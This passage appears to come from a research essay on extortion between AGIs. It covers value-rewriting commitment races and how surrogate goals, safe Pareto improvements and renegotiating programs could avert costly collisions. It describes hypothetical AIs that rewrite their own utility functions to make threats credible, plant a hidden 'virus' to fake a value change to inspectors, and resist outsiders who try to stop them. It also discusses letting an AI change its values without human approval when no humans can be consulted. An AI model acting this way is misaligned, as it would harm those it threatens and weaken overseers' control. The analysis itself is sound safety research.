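Suppose the extorter announces that it will do 100 units of harm to any target that hardens. Once a target has hardened, punishing it only leaves the extorter 5 units worse off. The announcement is therefore no more credible than the threat in the original story, and the extorter has to make it credible in the same way, by making itself want to punish hardening.

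If the target learns of this while it still has its original values, it will stay soft, because hardening would cost it 100 and staying soft costs it 10. If it has already hardened, the extorter punishes it, and the losses are the same as in a collision. The payoffs are the same as for the original threat, but the extorter now demands that the target stay soft. The target can respond by hardening before it learns about the punishment, and the extorter can respond by committing to the punishment earlier still. Threatening to punish hardening therefore makes the race start earlier without settling who wins it. It also worsens the problem that *The Commitment Races problem* describes, since agents that commit earlier know less when they do.

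In *Commitment and Extortion* (2007), Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer studied players who make absolutely binding commitments in a fixed order. A commitment can depend on what other players do or on what they commit to. With two players, the second type adds nothing to the first, and committing first never hurts a player who can make its actions depend on the other's. An extorter that commits first can commit to harming the target unless it is paid, and this covers a target that later commits to refusing, since that target doesn't pay. But the result assumes a fixed order, whereas in a commitment race the two sides compete to commit first.

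Commitments about commitments can matter when there are three players. In one game that Harrenstein and colleagues analyze, the second player to commit could threaten the third into doing what it wants. The first player can prevent this by committing to a response that would leave the second worse off for making the threat. The first and third players both end up better off than if the threat had succeeded. So a powerful outsider might stop an extorter from committing to a threat at all, if the outsider commits early enough.

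Punishing a hardened target may also be worthwhile by the extorter's original values if other targets are watching. The extorter loses 5 units by punishing and gains 10 for every target that stays soft as a result, so dissuading even one is enough. But punishment has no effect on targets that have already changed permanently, and it might lead the others to join forces against the extorter. The extorter also has to know which targets have hardened. A target could avoid punishment by hiding its new values, but then they would no longer deter anyone.

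### Threatening someone else who cares

Even if nobody punishes a target for hardening, an extorter can still threaten what the target values and demand payment from someone else. In Baumann's example, Alice's relatives also want her to live, so if only Alice hardens, an extorter can threaten to kill her unless her relatives pay.

Suppose ten agents would each lose 100 units if an extorter destroyed something they all value, and nine of them harden. The extorter can demand 10 units from the tenth, which pays. The other nine pay nothing, but they depend on the tenth to keep paying. If the tenth hardened too, inspecting extorters would leave all ten alone, but a blind extorter that threatened any of them could spend 5 units to carry out its threat, and the group would lose 1,000. Each agent might therefore prefer that one of the others stay soft.

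An extorter could instead threaten all ten at once. According to Baumann, each would then be tempted to refuse and hope that the others paid. Each would also worry about paying and suffering the harm anyway because someone else had refused. This might discourage the extorter. Baumann wonders whether one agent could protect itself by splitting into many, but isn't confident that it would work. Shared values offer better protection if those who hold them can retaliate together, since an extorter that threatens one of them then risks retaliation from all ten. They also help if the extorter holds some of the same values, because carrying out the threat would then hurt it too.

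### Competition that wears away the original values

Extorters look for vulnerable targets, so each target has a reason to be a little harder to extort than the others. Miller and colleagues expect that, all else equal, a blackmailer will choose the person least inclined to take revenge when it would harm them too. This rivalry is most extreme in the very competitive environment mentioned earlier, where falling slightly behind is fatal. Miller and colleagues assume that the AGIs there have the same technology and don't coordinate to reduce the competition.

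Miller and colleagues illustrate the result with a classroom example. Lord Voldemort destroys a starving city's remaining food and offers to free 70% of its people from the need to eat, choosing those who mutilate themselves the most. If the winners were much better off than dead, some of the losers would have mutilated themselves more to take their places. So nearly everyone ends up either dead or mutilated almost to death.

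The AGIs cut away their original values. Suppose each AGI devotes some share of its utility function to influencing others, and a larger share brings it more resources. If many AGIs can barely survive, that share approaches 100%. They could avoid this by agreeing on a maximum, just as the city's people could have agreed to limit their injuries. Cheating would be fairly easy to detect, because changing one's values influences others only if they can see the change. But an AGI might cheat by showing its new values to just one neighbor.

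The weight on the original values probably wouldn't fall to zero, because an AGI would have reason to protect them when it first changed its utility function. Miller and colleagues describe an AGI that wants only paperclips and agrees to value thumbtacks equally to seal an alliance. A more powerful AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless both allies adopt its values. The allies are better off agreeing by their new values, so the first AGI ends up opposed to paperclips, the only thing it originally wanted. It could have prevented this by making itself unwilling to accept any later change that was bad by its original values. But allies might trust it less if its old values still limited how it could change.

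It isn't clear that such competition would make collisions more common. An agent that can barely survive can't spare the 5 units it takes to punish a refusal, let alone the 100 it would lose by refusing, so agents that often collided would die out. Agents that had mostly stopped caring about others would also be harder to extort with threats against those others, but they would have little reason to protect them from anything else.

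## Whether either side can back out after a collision

Suppose a hardened extorter has threatened a hardened target, and the target has refused. Each reads the other's values and sees what is about to happen, but the extorter hasn't carried out the threat yet. A skeptic might hope that two capable agents would back out at this point. The table shows the three ways the meeting can still end, with the extorter's payoff first. It uses the penalties from the running example, 6 for dropping a refused threat and 91 for paying.

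| How the meeting ends | By original values | By present values |
|---|---|---|
| The extorter drops the threat | 0, 0 | −6, 0 |
| The target pays | 10, −10 | 10, −101 |
| The extorter executes the threat | −5, −100 | −5, −100 |

If either agent gave way, both would be better off by their original values. But under their rewritten values, each wants the other to give way and would rather see the threat executed than give way itself.

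Other kinds of commitment leave more room for regret. Suppose the extorter had kept its original values and handed the button to a machine that presses it an hour after any refusal. The extorter would spend that hour trying to unplug the machine, and the target would help. If the extorter had sworn an oath instead, it would look for an excuse to break the oath. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) lists three kinds of agent that could carry out a threat on someone's behalf: people eager to punish, machines that retaliate automatically, and the person's own future self, altered to be willing. Someone who relies on other people or a machine can still want to call off the punishment, but an altered self wants to carry it out.

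### Making oneself willing to do harm

Kavka asks whether it could be right to alter oneself in this way. He imagines a defender who can very likely prevent a terrible and unjust attack, but only by really intending to retaliate in a way that would harm innocent people. If the attack came anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka argues that forming the intention is right, because so much is at stake and the defender will probably never have to act on it.

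But a rational and morally good defender can't simply decide to have this intention, because it sees conclusive reasons against the act. It would first have to come to care more about retribution than about protecting innocent people, perhaps through a program of reeducation. Kavka calls this self-corruption and concludes that it is sometimes morally right. He adds that a defender who is already corrupt in this way might be wrong to reform.

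Kavka's argument doesn't justify hardening against an opponent that has visibly hardened too, because he assumes that the intention to retaliate would very likely deter the attack. His case against reforming also depends on deterrence, so it no longer applies once deterrence has failed. The defender should then reform at once by its original standards, but it no longer holds them.

### Is it rational to go ahead?

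Other philosophers have asked whether carrying out a failed threat could be rational, leaving morality aside. David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliation, it is also rational to retaliate when the policy fails to deter. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, agreed that forming the intention to retaliate can be rational but denied that this makes retaliating rational. Forming the intention and acting on it are different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong, even if the first causes the second.

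Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier gave up much of his earlier position. On his revised view, it is rational to act on a commitment only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if it had never made the commitment. He applies this to a puzzle of Kavka's, in which someone pays you a million dollars tonight if you sincerely intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. Gauthier thinks you should drink it even after the money has arrived, because you are still far better off than if you had never formed the intention. Carrying out a failed threat is not rational on this view, because it leaves the threatener worse off than if it had made no threat.

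By this test, both sides of a collision should back out. The extorter would have 0 if it had never made the threat, but will have −5 if it carries the threat out. The target would have lost 10 if it had never hardened, but will lose 100 if it refuses.

However, Gauthier allows an exception for threats that belong to a general policy. An agent may then count all the gains the policy has brought or can be expected to bring. An extorter that has already collected 10 from one other target is still 5 ahead after executing a threat. A target needs a longer record. Suppose its hardening has already kept away ten extorters that would each have taken 10. Without hardening, it would have lost 100 to them and would have to pay another 10 this time, so refusing leaves it 10 better off than if it had never hardened. Two agents with successful records could therefore collide, and on Gauthier's revised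 view it would be rational for the extorter to execute its threat and for the target to refuse.

The exception doesn't extend to what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring such disaster on the threatener that no policy could make up for it. A rational agent can't sincerely make one, because it knows it would have no reason to carry it out. But this limit doesn't rule out threats of a catastrophe for others that would do the extorter little harm. Gauthier mentions that a policy of resisting threats may be the rational response to a threatener, and that threats might be altogether irrational among fully rational people. He doesn't work out what happens when an agent with a policy of carrying out its threats faces one with a policy of resisting them.

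### The bomb and the coconut

Derek Parfit considered such a meeting in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), which returns to an example from his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Two people live on a desert island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. One has a bomb and, to enslave the other, becomes a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out threats. The other becomes a threat-ignorer and is free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the threat-fulfiller threatens to blow them both up unless the threat-ignorer hands over a coconut.

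Parfit thinks that it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but that it would be irrational to refuse to hand over the coconut. He reports that Gauthier first accepted that refusing was rational, but later added the condition that the threat-ignorer must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made their life go better. Parfit replies with a case in which being a threat-ignorer once saved the threat-ignorer's life. The disposition has then done more good than harm, even if it now proves fatal, so refusing is still rational on Gauthier's later view. Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Dying for the sake of a past benefit makes little sense when the threat-ignorer could hand over the coconut and soon be free.

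Parfit also considers a threat-ignorer who tries to hand over the coconut but can't. He says this inability wouldn't make the refusal rational, since it comes only from the person's own disposition. Like the extorter with the machine, this person wants to live and would get rid of the disposition if they could, whereas a hardened target wants to refuse.

*Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) argues that Gauthier and his critics wrongly treated preferences as fixed. If an agent adopts a disposition to retaliate but keeps its old preferences, those preferences give it a reason to drop the disposition as soon as deterrence fails. MacIntosh therefore proposes that the agent change its preferences so that, if attacked, it prefers retaliation to everything else. The agent makes this change because it serves its old preferences. After an attack, retaliating serves its new preferences, and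 the old ones can't give it a reason to change back because it no longer has them.

Discussing a similar idea, Lewis had objected that someone who implants a desire to retaliate may find it conflicts with everything else they want. Acting on it would then satisfy that one desire without serving their desires as a whole. MacIntosh answers that agents have to revise their whole set of desires. In the running example, a penalty of 4 adds a desire too weak to outweigh the extorter's concern for money, while a penalty of 6 changes what the extorter wants on balance.

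MacIntosh describes one odd case in which the changed agent would want to change its values again. Someone stops it from retaliating but offers to retaliate on its behalf if it becomes a pacifist. It would accept, because this is the only way to get the retaliation it wants.

The dispute therefore matters most for agents that rely on a policy or a theory of rationality without changing what they want. A good argument might persuade such an agent to back out after a collision. Parfit's argument wouldn't persuade a hardened target to give in, because the target could agree that refusing is terrible for its original interests and still prefer to refuse.

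### Deleting the penalty

An agent that can rewrite its values once can presumably do so again, but whether it would want to depends on what it cares about. If the extorter cares only about the number its utility function produces, it could delete the penalty after the refusal, drop the threat, and score 0 instead of −5. This resembles what Miller and colleagues call wireheading, in which an AGI manipulates its own measure of success instead of achieving what we thought it wanted. But a hardened extorter that judges this plan by its present values scores it at −6 because it leads to a dropped threat, so the extorter keeps the penalty.

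An extorter that would delete its penalty after a refusal can't frighten a target that knows this. Rewriting values to commit works only for agents that judge changes to their values by their current values, and they won't want to change back.

### A clause that cancels the commitment

The agents could instead plan for a collision when they harden, each adding a clause that restores its original values if it finds that the other side has hardened too. If both have the clause, both revert, the threat becomes empty, and they end at 0 and 0.

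Each side can do at least as well, and possibly better, by leaving the clause out when the other has it. If only the target has the clause, it meets a hardened extorter, goes soft and pays 10. If only the extorter has it, the extorter gives up and the target keeps its money. If neither has it, they collide. These are the payoffs of the original game, with "has the clause" in place of "keeps its original values", so the agents have the same problem deciding whether to include the clause that they had deciding whether to harden.

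An exception for hardened extorters removes everything the target gained by hardening. With that exception, the target behaves as it would with its original values, refusing empty threats and paying when it believes the extorter will follow through.

If a soft target knows that an extorter's clause commits it to give up on finding a hardened target, it can harden after the demand arrives and lose nothing. Without the clause, hardening at that point would make the target lose 100 instead of 10. The extorter could restrict the clause to targets that hardened before the threat, but it would need reliable evidence of when they did so. Targets would also have a strong incentive to harden early, even against blind extorters, because a collision would no longer harm them. An extorter that commits blindly to discourage hardening would therefore defeat its own purpose by adding the clause.

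Parfit considers a similar exception, in which the threat-ignorer ignores threats except when doing so would be disastrous. He quotes Gauthier's answer that any qualification might make the disposition less valuable in advance. This seems right if others can read the target's disposition, because an extorter would only have to make a threat that would be disastrous to ignore.

### Values that still count the original ones

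A small penalty leaves more room for a settlement than a large one, because the agent's original concerns still affect its choice. In the running example, each agent's penalty is barely large enough to make it go through with the collision. Suppose they consider a payment of 5 units instead of 10, and each counts this as giving in. The extorter scores 5 − 6 = −1, better than −5. The target scores −5 − 91 = −96, better than −100. Both would prefer any payment between 1 and 9 units to the collision.

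Such a payment exists only if the two penalties add up to less than 105, the total the agents lose in a collision. Here they add up to 97. A target with a penalty of 100 would accept no payment.

Tossing a coin can work with somewhat larger penalties, because only the loser has to give in. Suppose the penalties are 15 for the extorter and 150 for the target, and the agents toss a fair coin to decide whether the target pays 10 or the extorter drops the threat. The extorter expects (10 − 15)/2 = −2.5 and the target expects −160/2 = −80, so both prefer the toss to execution. But the loser will then want to fight, since paying is worth −160 to the target and dropping the threat is worth −15 to the extorter. Clifton and colleagues describe the same problem for two countries that might draw lots for a holy site. The agents would have to bind themselves to the result before the toss, perhaps by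 changing their values again. Given their present values, both would want to do this. But if the extorter's penalty is above 20 or the target's is above 190, at least one of them would rather collide than toss a fair coin.

Either settlement, a payment of 5 or an even chance of 10, is worth 5 units to the extorter by its original values. Extorters that expect hardened targets to settle like this have a reason to threaten them, so hardening no longer protects a target even from an extorter that inspects it first.

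Miller and colleagues propose a safeguard in which an agent rejects any later change that is bad by its earlier values. This doesn't help either. It might stop a hardened extorter from becoming even worse by its original values, but to back out, the extorter needs to make a change that is good by those values and bad by its present ones. A rule that only blocks changes won't make it do so.

### A hidden return to the old values

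Miller and colleagues suggest a way for an agent to fake a lasting change of values. It hides a virus near its code that will later restore its current utility function, and then actually changes that function. An inspector who reads the agent's new values would find nothing false, because the agent does hold them.

Other agents will suspect that the changed agent carries a hidden virus that will restore its old values, so they will look for evidence of change that is hard to fake. The changed agent will look for the virus too, because it doesn't want its old values back. In the story that opens the draft by Miller and colleagues, an AGI that once wanted only paperclips worries that its past self planted such a virus and gave it false memories to hide it. It uses considerable computing power to search for the virus and briefly considers destroying itself, but decides that the risk is too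 small to justify doing so. Miller and colleagues expect many AGIs to take similar precautions, and note that the resources required make changing one's values less attractive.

The outcome of a collision depends on whose virus acts first. If the extorter gets its old values back first, it drops the threat and neither side loses anything. If the target gets its old values back while the extorter is still hardened, the target pays 10. Each agent therefore has a reason to set its own virus to act later than the other's, and both viruses could act too late.

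The extorter may not need to hide its ability to back out, though. A soft target pays if it sees more than a 10% chance of execution. Suppose everyone knows that the extorter has a mechanism that will restore its original values after a refusal 80% of the time. The remaining 20% chance of execution would still make a soft target pay. In a collision, the extorter would lose 1 unit on average instead of 5, and the target 20 instead of 100. But blind threats would become more attractive, because they would be profitable as long as fewer than 10 in 11 targets had hardened, instead of 2 in 3. Even just below that limit, the average blind threat would do about 18 units of harm, compared with about 67 just below the old one.

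A target can back out less freely. An extorter makes a threat if it sees more than a one-in-three chance of payment, so a target whose original values returned more than a third of the time would attract threats again.

The mechanism also has to survive the hardened extorter's attempts to remove it. With a penalty of 6, the extorter values executing a refused threat only 1 unit more than dropping it, so once a target has refused, it gains 0.8 units by disabling the mechanism. With a penalty of 6,000, it gains almost 4,800. Although the larger penalty makes no difference in a normal meeting, it gives the extorter a much stronger reason to disable its own means of backing out.

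### What kind of conflict this is

Clifton and colleagues sort conflicts between rational agents by their causes. Agents may fight because they have private information about their strength or willingness to fight and don't want to reveal it. They may be unable to commit to a peaceful settlement. Or they may fail to coordinate, for example because each commits to demands without knowing what the other has committed to. In all these cases, there is some outcome both would prefer to the conflict.

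Sometimes there is no settlement that both sides prefer to continued conflict. Clifton and colleagues give the examples of a spiteful agent, which wants the other side to do badly, and an unforgiving one, which would rather punish the other side indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Two unforgiving agents that want different settlements act as if they had made incompatible commitments, even though they never chose to commit.

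Hardened agents chose to harden, and while choosing they faced a coordination problem, because each was guessing what the other would do. Once they have hardened, they can be as unforgiving as agents that were like that from the start. Clifton and colleagues think it unlikely that an agent would lose nothing from conflict by its own values, and they trace milder conflict-prone preferences to training or to mistakes in learning what people want. Hardening is another way for such preferences to arise.

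Remedies for a failure of coordination have to be in place before the agents' values change. Clifton and colleagues suggest, for instance, that agents could agree to try a second bargaining process if their first commitments clash, and a third if that fails too. Two hardened agents could still set up such a process after a collision, but only if both expected to do better that way than by fighting, as in the coin toss.

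Remedies for the other causes don't help much at this stage. Letting the agents inspect each other's code can prevent a collision, but here each already knows what the other wants. Better ways of making binding agreements would help them honor a coin toss, but not if their penalties are so large that no agreement is acceptable to both. Clifton and colleagues also warn that more credible commitments could encourage agents to commit to threats more often.

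They suggest removing training environments that reward preferences for conflict and testing systems for such preferences. Developers would have to do both well before any threat. After a collision, an outsider could try to buy the extorter off. With a penalty of 6, slightly more than 1 unit would be enough. With a penalty of 6,000, it would take more than 5,995, and other extorters would learn that bystanders pay. An outsider that could take the button away wouldn't have to pay anything, however large the penalty. But the extorter would try to stop it, whereas an extorter that had only set up a machine would welcome the help.

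## Changes of values that avoid a collision

An outsider can prevent the harm by taking the button away, without getting either side to give in. The agents could do something similar themselves if they acted before they met. They would keep the threats and refusals and change only what follows a refusal, so that the extorter can carry out its threat without destroying anything the target originally valued.

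### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals, which draw threats toward something harmless, are one way to avoid a collision. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term in a blog post in 2017.

In Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice fears death threats, so she adds a term to her utility function that makes her strongly averse to the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. She keeps her old values. Since such spheres rarely occur, the new term doesn't affect her everyday choices. An extorter, Bob, then threatens to make one unless she pays. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, she is horrified, but she is still alive.

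To keep the change neutral, Alice has to give in to sphere threats exactly as often as she would have given in to death threats. If she gave in less often, Bob would do better to threaten her life, and if she gave in more often, she would attract more extortion.

Bob also has to believe that Alice has changed, because he chooses his threat by what he thinks she values. If he thinks the change is a trick, he threatens her life. She still wants to live, so she responds as she would have without the surrogate goal, and it has done no harm. Alice could just pretend to care about spheres, but Bob might see through it. Once she really does care, she would prefer that nobody knew, so it is easier to announce the change before making it, as Baumann notes. Developers could also give an AI system a surrogate goal from the start.

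Even an extorter that believes in the surrogate goal might threaten both it and the original goal to make the threat as frightening as possible. Baumann proposes making Alice's aversion grow without limit as the sphere gets bigger, so that an extorter can raise the stakes with a bigger sphere instead.

### The sphere in the running example

A platinum sphere of that size would weigh almost 900 kilograms, so the extorter in the button story couldn't afford one. Suppose the target instead chooses a glass sphere, which costs 4.9 units to make, and gives itself a loss of 100 if anyone makes the sphere to carry out a threat.

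| What the extorter does after a refusal | Extorter | Target, by its new values | Target, by its original values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the button | −5 | −100 | −100 |
| Makes the sphere | −4.9 | −100 | 0 |

By its new values, the target loses as much from the sphere as from the button. It still pays 10 if it sees more than a 10% chance that the extorter will follow through, and a penalty of 91 for paying still makes it refuse. The extorter slightly prefers to threaten the sphere because it loses less by carrying out that threat. It can demand as much as before, and the threat is now worth making at a 32.9% chance of payment instead of 33.3%. In a collision, though, the two agents together lose 4.9 units by their original values instead of 105.

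That result depends on the price of the sphere. If it cost 8 units, the extorter would go back to the button. If it cost 1 unit, the extorter would need only a 1 in 11 chance of payment, so the target would face more threats. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models how the price affects a negotiated ransom. With a fully credible threat, the Nash bargaining solution sets the ransom at half the difference between the two sides' losses from execution. The ransom is 47.5 units if execution costs the extorter 5, and 49.5 if it costs 1. So a badly chosen surrogate goal worsens the target's position, though in this example mostly by attracting threats and only slightly by raising the ransom. The target may not know enough to choose well, because, as Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, neither side will usually know exactly how attractive each threat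 is compared with the other.

Choosing a surrogate is even harder when agents share values. If ten agents care about the same thing and each adopts a different sphere, an extorter can target one of them with a sphere or all ten with the original threat. Baumann suggests that agents with similar goals should adopt similar surrogates, but doesn't see how they would coordinate on something so arbitrary.

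Blind extorters are a further difficulty because they are the ones that collide with hardened targets, and an extorter that avoids all information about its target won't learn about the sphere. But it only has reason to avoid learning whether the target will pay. It can safely find out what the target fears, and doing so saves it money on every refused threat. The saving is only 0.1 units, so to give the extorter more reason to look, the target might choose a sphere that costs 4 units.

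### Surrogate goal first, hardening second

If the extorter has hardened but hasn't yet made a threat, a surrogate goal works as well as ever, because the extorter wants to carry out whatever threat it makes and can still choose the sphere as its threat. Once it has bound itself to pressing the button, it is too late for a surrogate goal to redirect the threat to the sphere.

A target that has already hardened would gladly adopt a surrogate goal, because it would still refuse but collisions would no longer destroy its money. But if extorters expect targets to harden first and then adopt surrogate goals, they have a good reason not to cooperate.

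To see why, suppose the extorter threatens every target it believes is soft, and its check fails to detect hardening half the time. Without surrogate goals, a hardened target loses 50 on average and a soft one loses 10, so the target stays soft. If the target instead plans to harden first and adopt the sphere afterwards, it expects, while it still has its original values, to lose nothing from a refused threat, so it hardens. Extorters then meet more refusals than they would without surrogate goals. They can respond by committing to the button, whatever targets say they care about.

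A target doesn't cause this problem if it adopts the surrogate goal before deciding whether to harden. It then counts each sphere as a loss of 100, so it stays soft, just as it would have without the surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore takes seriously the possibility that surrogate goals work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

### Would the target keep its new goal?

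Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, independently considered a similar idea and rejected it. He worries that an AGI that represents human values exactly also represents the worst possible outcome, which extorters could then threaten. Designers could try to prevent this by making the AGI believe that the worst possible thing is a piece of paper with a certain string of characters on it. But the AGI would notice that nobody would write that string if the AGI didn't care about it, so it would leave the goal out when it built its successor. Yudkowsky suggests that the surrogate might instead be something that would occasionally happen anyway and takes little effort to prevent, so that the AGI has a reason to keep caring about it.

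Baumann adds that once the agent cares about platinum spheres, it might protect them with another surrogate goal. The reply is that the agent can fix its new values in place by also caring about keeping them. In the comments on the essay, Baumann says that extorters might punish an agent for deleting the goal, because that would unfairly improve its bargaining position. A commenter objects that an agent with a rule against deleting the goal would look for ways around the rule, such as changing its decision theory or ending its own existence.

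In the running example, the target has less reason to delete the goal than Yudkowsky's argument suggests. It would judge the deletion by its present values, under which a destroyed fortune and a glass sphere are equally bad. If it visibly stopped caring about the sphere, extorters would go back to threatening its money about as easily. The target would gain only if the sphere had been much easier to threaten. If it deleted the goal in secret, extorters would go on making spheres, which would be a disaster by its present values.

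Adding a second surrogate is more tempting, since it would protect the sphere just as the sphere protects the money. A chain of surrogates does no direct harm by the target's original values. But if the target expects to add another surrogate after deciding whether to harden, it no longer has anything to fear when it decides, which brings back the problem of order. The target might have to rule out further surrogates to keep extorters' cooperation.

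### Improvements that don't depend on how agents bargain

The extorter and the target can both benefit from the sphere without agreeing on a fair payment or on the chance of a refusal. Oesterheld and Conitzer generalized this feature in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). In their model, players send representatives to play a game for them. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that guarantees that every player does at least as well as under the default instructions. Nobody has to estimate how the representatives would have played.

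Giving a representative new values works only if the others can verify those values. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, think such verification is unattainable when the decisions happen in people's minds, so they look for promises that others can check afterwards. In one version, the players write their moves on slips of paper and turn them over together. These moves have no effect in themselves, but the players have promised to bring about a particular real outcome for each combination of moves.

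Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken. If both players dare, each gets −9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0, but it never would because swerving always gives it a higher payoff. By using this option and paying each other, the players can turn every payoff *v* into 0.5*v* + 2.5. Each player then gets −2 if both dare and 4 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player still gets 5 and the other gets 3. Because the change only rescales each player's payoffs, they should play the same way as before, and nobody ends up worse off.

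The same method fails for the button when the story is modeled as a single choice in which the extorter threatens or doesn't and the target pays or refuses. Neither a payment nor the absence of a threat wastes anything, so the agents can't improve either outcome for one side without hurting the other, and the payoffs of both outcomes have to stay fixed. But a rule of the form *mv* + *b* that leaves two different payoffs fixed leaves all of them fixed, including the target's −100 in a collision. A surrogate goal avoids this problem because the game has to stay the same only when judged by the target's new values, and can be better when judged by its original ones.

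Sauerberg and Oesterheld also propose selling a bet on the result to an outsider, which does work for the button. The extorter and the target promise that if their slips of paper show a collision, the extorter will leave the button alone and each will pay the outsider what they would have lost, 5 from the extorter and 100 from the target. They sell this promise in advance and split the price. An outsider who sees a 10% chance of a collision should pay up to 10.5 units, so each agent gains up to 5.25. In a collision, the target still loses everything it brought, but the money goes to the outsider instead of being burned.

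This doesn't help much if the threatened harm is suffering, because the target may have no equivalent payment to make. It also has to come before hardening. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players haven't made any other commitments before the sale, because players could otherwise raise the price by committing to strategies that make a collision more likely. An extorter that already wants to press the real button would have a further reason to stay out.

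Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested the new methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. When players could make payments as well as promises, safe improvements were much more common, and larger, than with earlier methods. Payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, because they had more to bargain over.

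### Programs that renegotiate

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) take a different approach, in which agents keep their demands and add a fallback. Players submit computer programs that can read each other's code. A renegotiation program first works out what would happen if both sides followed their default programs. If the result would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement on it, they carry out the improvement. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

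For the button, the two programs could look like this:

- **Extorter:** Demand 10 units. If the target refuses, press the button, unless its program contains the same fallback as this one. In that case, leave the button alone.
- **Target:** Refuse to pay. If the extorter's program contains the same fallback as this one, destroy 10 of your own units.

If both programs contain the fallback, the extorter gets 0 and the target gets −10. Otherwise they get −5 and −100, as usual. The fallback gives each agent what it would have got by giving in. The target loses 10, as if it had paid, and the extorter gains nothing, as if it had dropped the threat. Neither can use the fallback to get more than that, so neither should mind offering it. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain assumptions, each player is willing to renegotiate at least as far as the lowest payoff it could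 get in any outcome that wastes nothing.

An agent could profit by leaving out the cancellation clauses discussed earlier, but one that leaves out this fallback just gets the collision.

The fallback doesn't have to be peaceful. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. In their fallback, both attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. They could also simulate a war and accept the result.

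Several assumptions have to hold before each side would want such a program:

- Each agent can read the other's program precisely, including what it would have done in other circumstances.
- They choose their programs independently, with neither moving first.
- Neither expects the other to treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate.
- When a fallback makes no difference to what an agent expects, it prefers to include it.

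The third is the most doubtful. The Center argues that an agent can offer the fallback only to those who don't bargain harder against it, so bargaining harder would defeat its own purpose. But an agent might not look closely enough at the other's program for this to work. It might check only whether the other side renegotiates at all, and be tougher on those that do.

The agents also have to propose the same fallback. The extorter might insist that the target hand over 5 units instead of destroying 10, and they would then have a second dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues deal with part of this problem by letting each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other's program. If the two sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap. The Center now thinks that the published version of this program needs reworking, because its fallback is unconditional,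 which invites exploitation.

### When the safety net encourages threats

Both programs make the same demands whether or not the other side renegotiates. But an agent that expects the fallback to limit its losses might choose a tougher program in the first place. A blind extorter, for example, previously needed a one-in-three chance of payment to make a threat worthwhile. Now any chance is enough, because it loses nothing if the target refuses. The target also risks less by refusing, because it loses at most 10, which is what it would have paid.

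If everyone reasoned this way, extorters would threaten everyone and targets would always refuse. Each meeting would end with the target destroying 10 units. That is far better than a collision but worse than no threat, and if the fallback failed, the result would be a disaster. The agents could remove the extorter's extra incentive by having the extorter destroy 5 units too.

The Center distinguishes two standards that an agent might have to meet before others will join in. Under "participation independence", its demands are the same as if the other side hadn't joined. Under "foreknowledge independence", they are the same as if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't join. An agent that always demands 60%, but would have demanded 50% if it had known there would be no safety net, meets the first standard but not the second. The Center doesn't yet know which standard agents would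 insist on. The second would make it more important to adopt surrogate goals early, since a target that sets its demands before adopting them has nothing at stake in the threats to come.

Renegotiation is also hard to add after hardening. An extorter with a penalty of 6 for dropping a refused threat would count the fallback as −6 and pressing the button as −5, so it would press the button. The extorter therefore has to exempt the fallback from its penalty when it hardens. A hardened target can join later if its penalty applies only to paying the extorter, because it would rather destroy 10 units than lose 100. If only one side can accept the fallback, the collision still happens.

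### How agents could lose these options

Safe Pareto improvements benefit everyone, so it would be surprising if very capable agents ignored them. The Center agrees that AIs will probably use them by default, and its April 2026 agenda is about the remaining risk that someone makes these improvements unavailable before AIs can use them.

This could happen in two ways. Agents might still be able to use a safe improvement but no longer want to, for example because someone has made demands in the wrong order and others no longer trust the arrangement. Or they might be unable to use one. The Center gives the example of a developer that forbids its AI to change its own values without human approval, a sensible precaution against an AI that drifts away from what people want. If a war between AIs had killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests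 an exception for surrogate goals when the AI has no way to consult humans.

The Center thinks an exception for surrogate goals would add very little risk. The level of risk depends on how reliably the AI can tell a surrogate goal from any other change to its values, and on who checks its judgment once no humans are available. A ban on changing values also prevents hardening, so an AI that obeyed it could still be extorted but couldn't cause a collision by rewriting its values. The worst case would be an AI that accepted the ban only after hardening, because it could then neither reverse the hardening nor redirect the threats against it. Giving the AI a surrogate goal during training would make the exception unnecessary, if developers could work out a suitable goal that early.

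Some of this work has started. The Center's *Summer Update 2026* reports a first round of tests of whether AI models will make commitments that unwisely rule out safe improvements. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out how to extend these tests. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to build surrogate goals into language models.

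### A waiting period before commitments bind

Surrogate goals and renegotiation make collisions less harmful, while the delay protocol is meant to prevent them by giving agents time to notice that their commitments clash. Agents publish their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain, and can withdraw them during a fixed period before they become binding.

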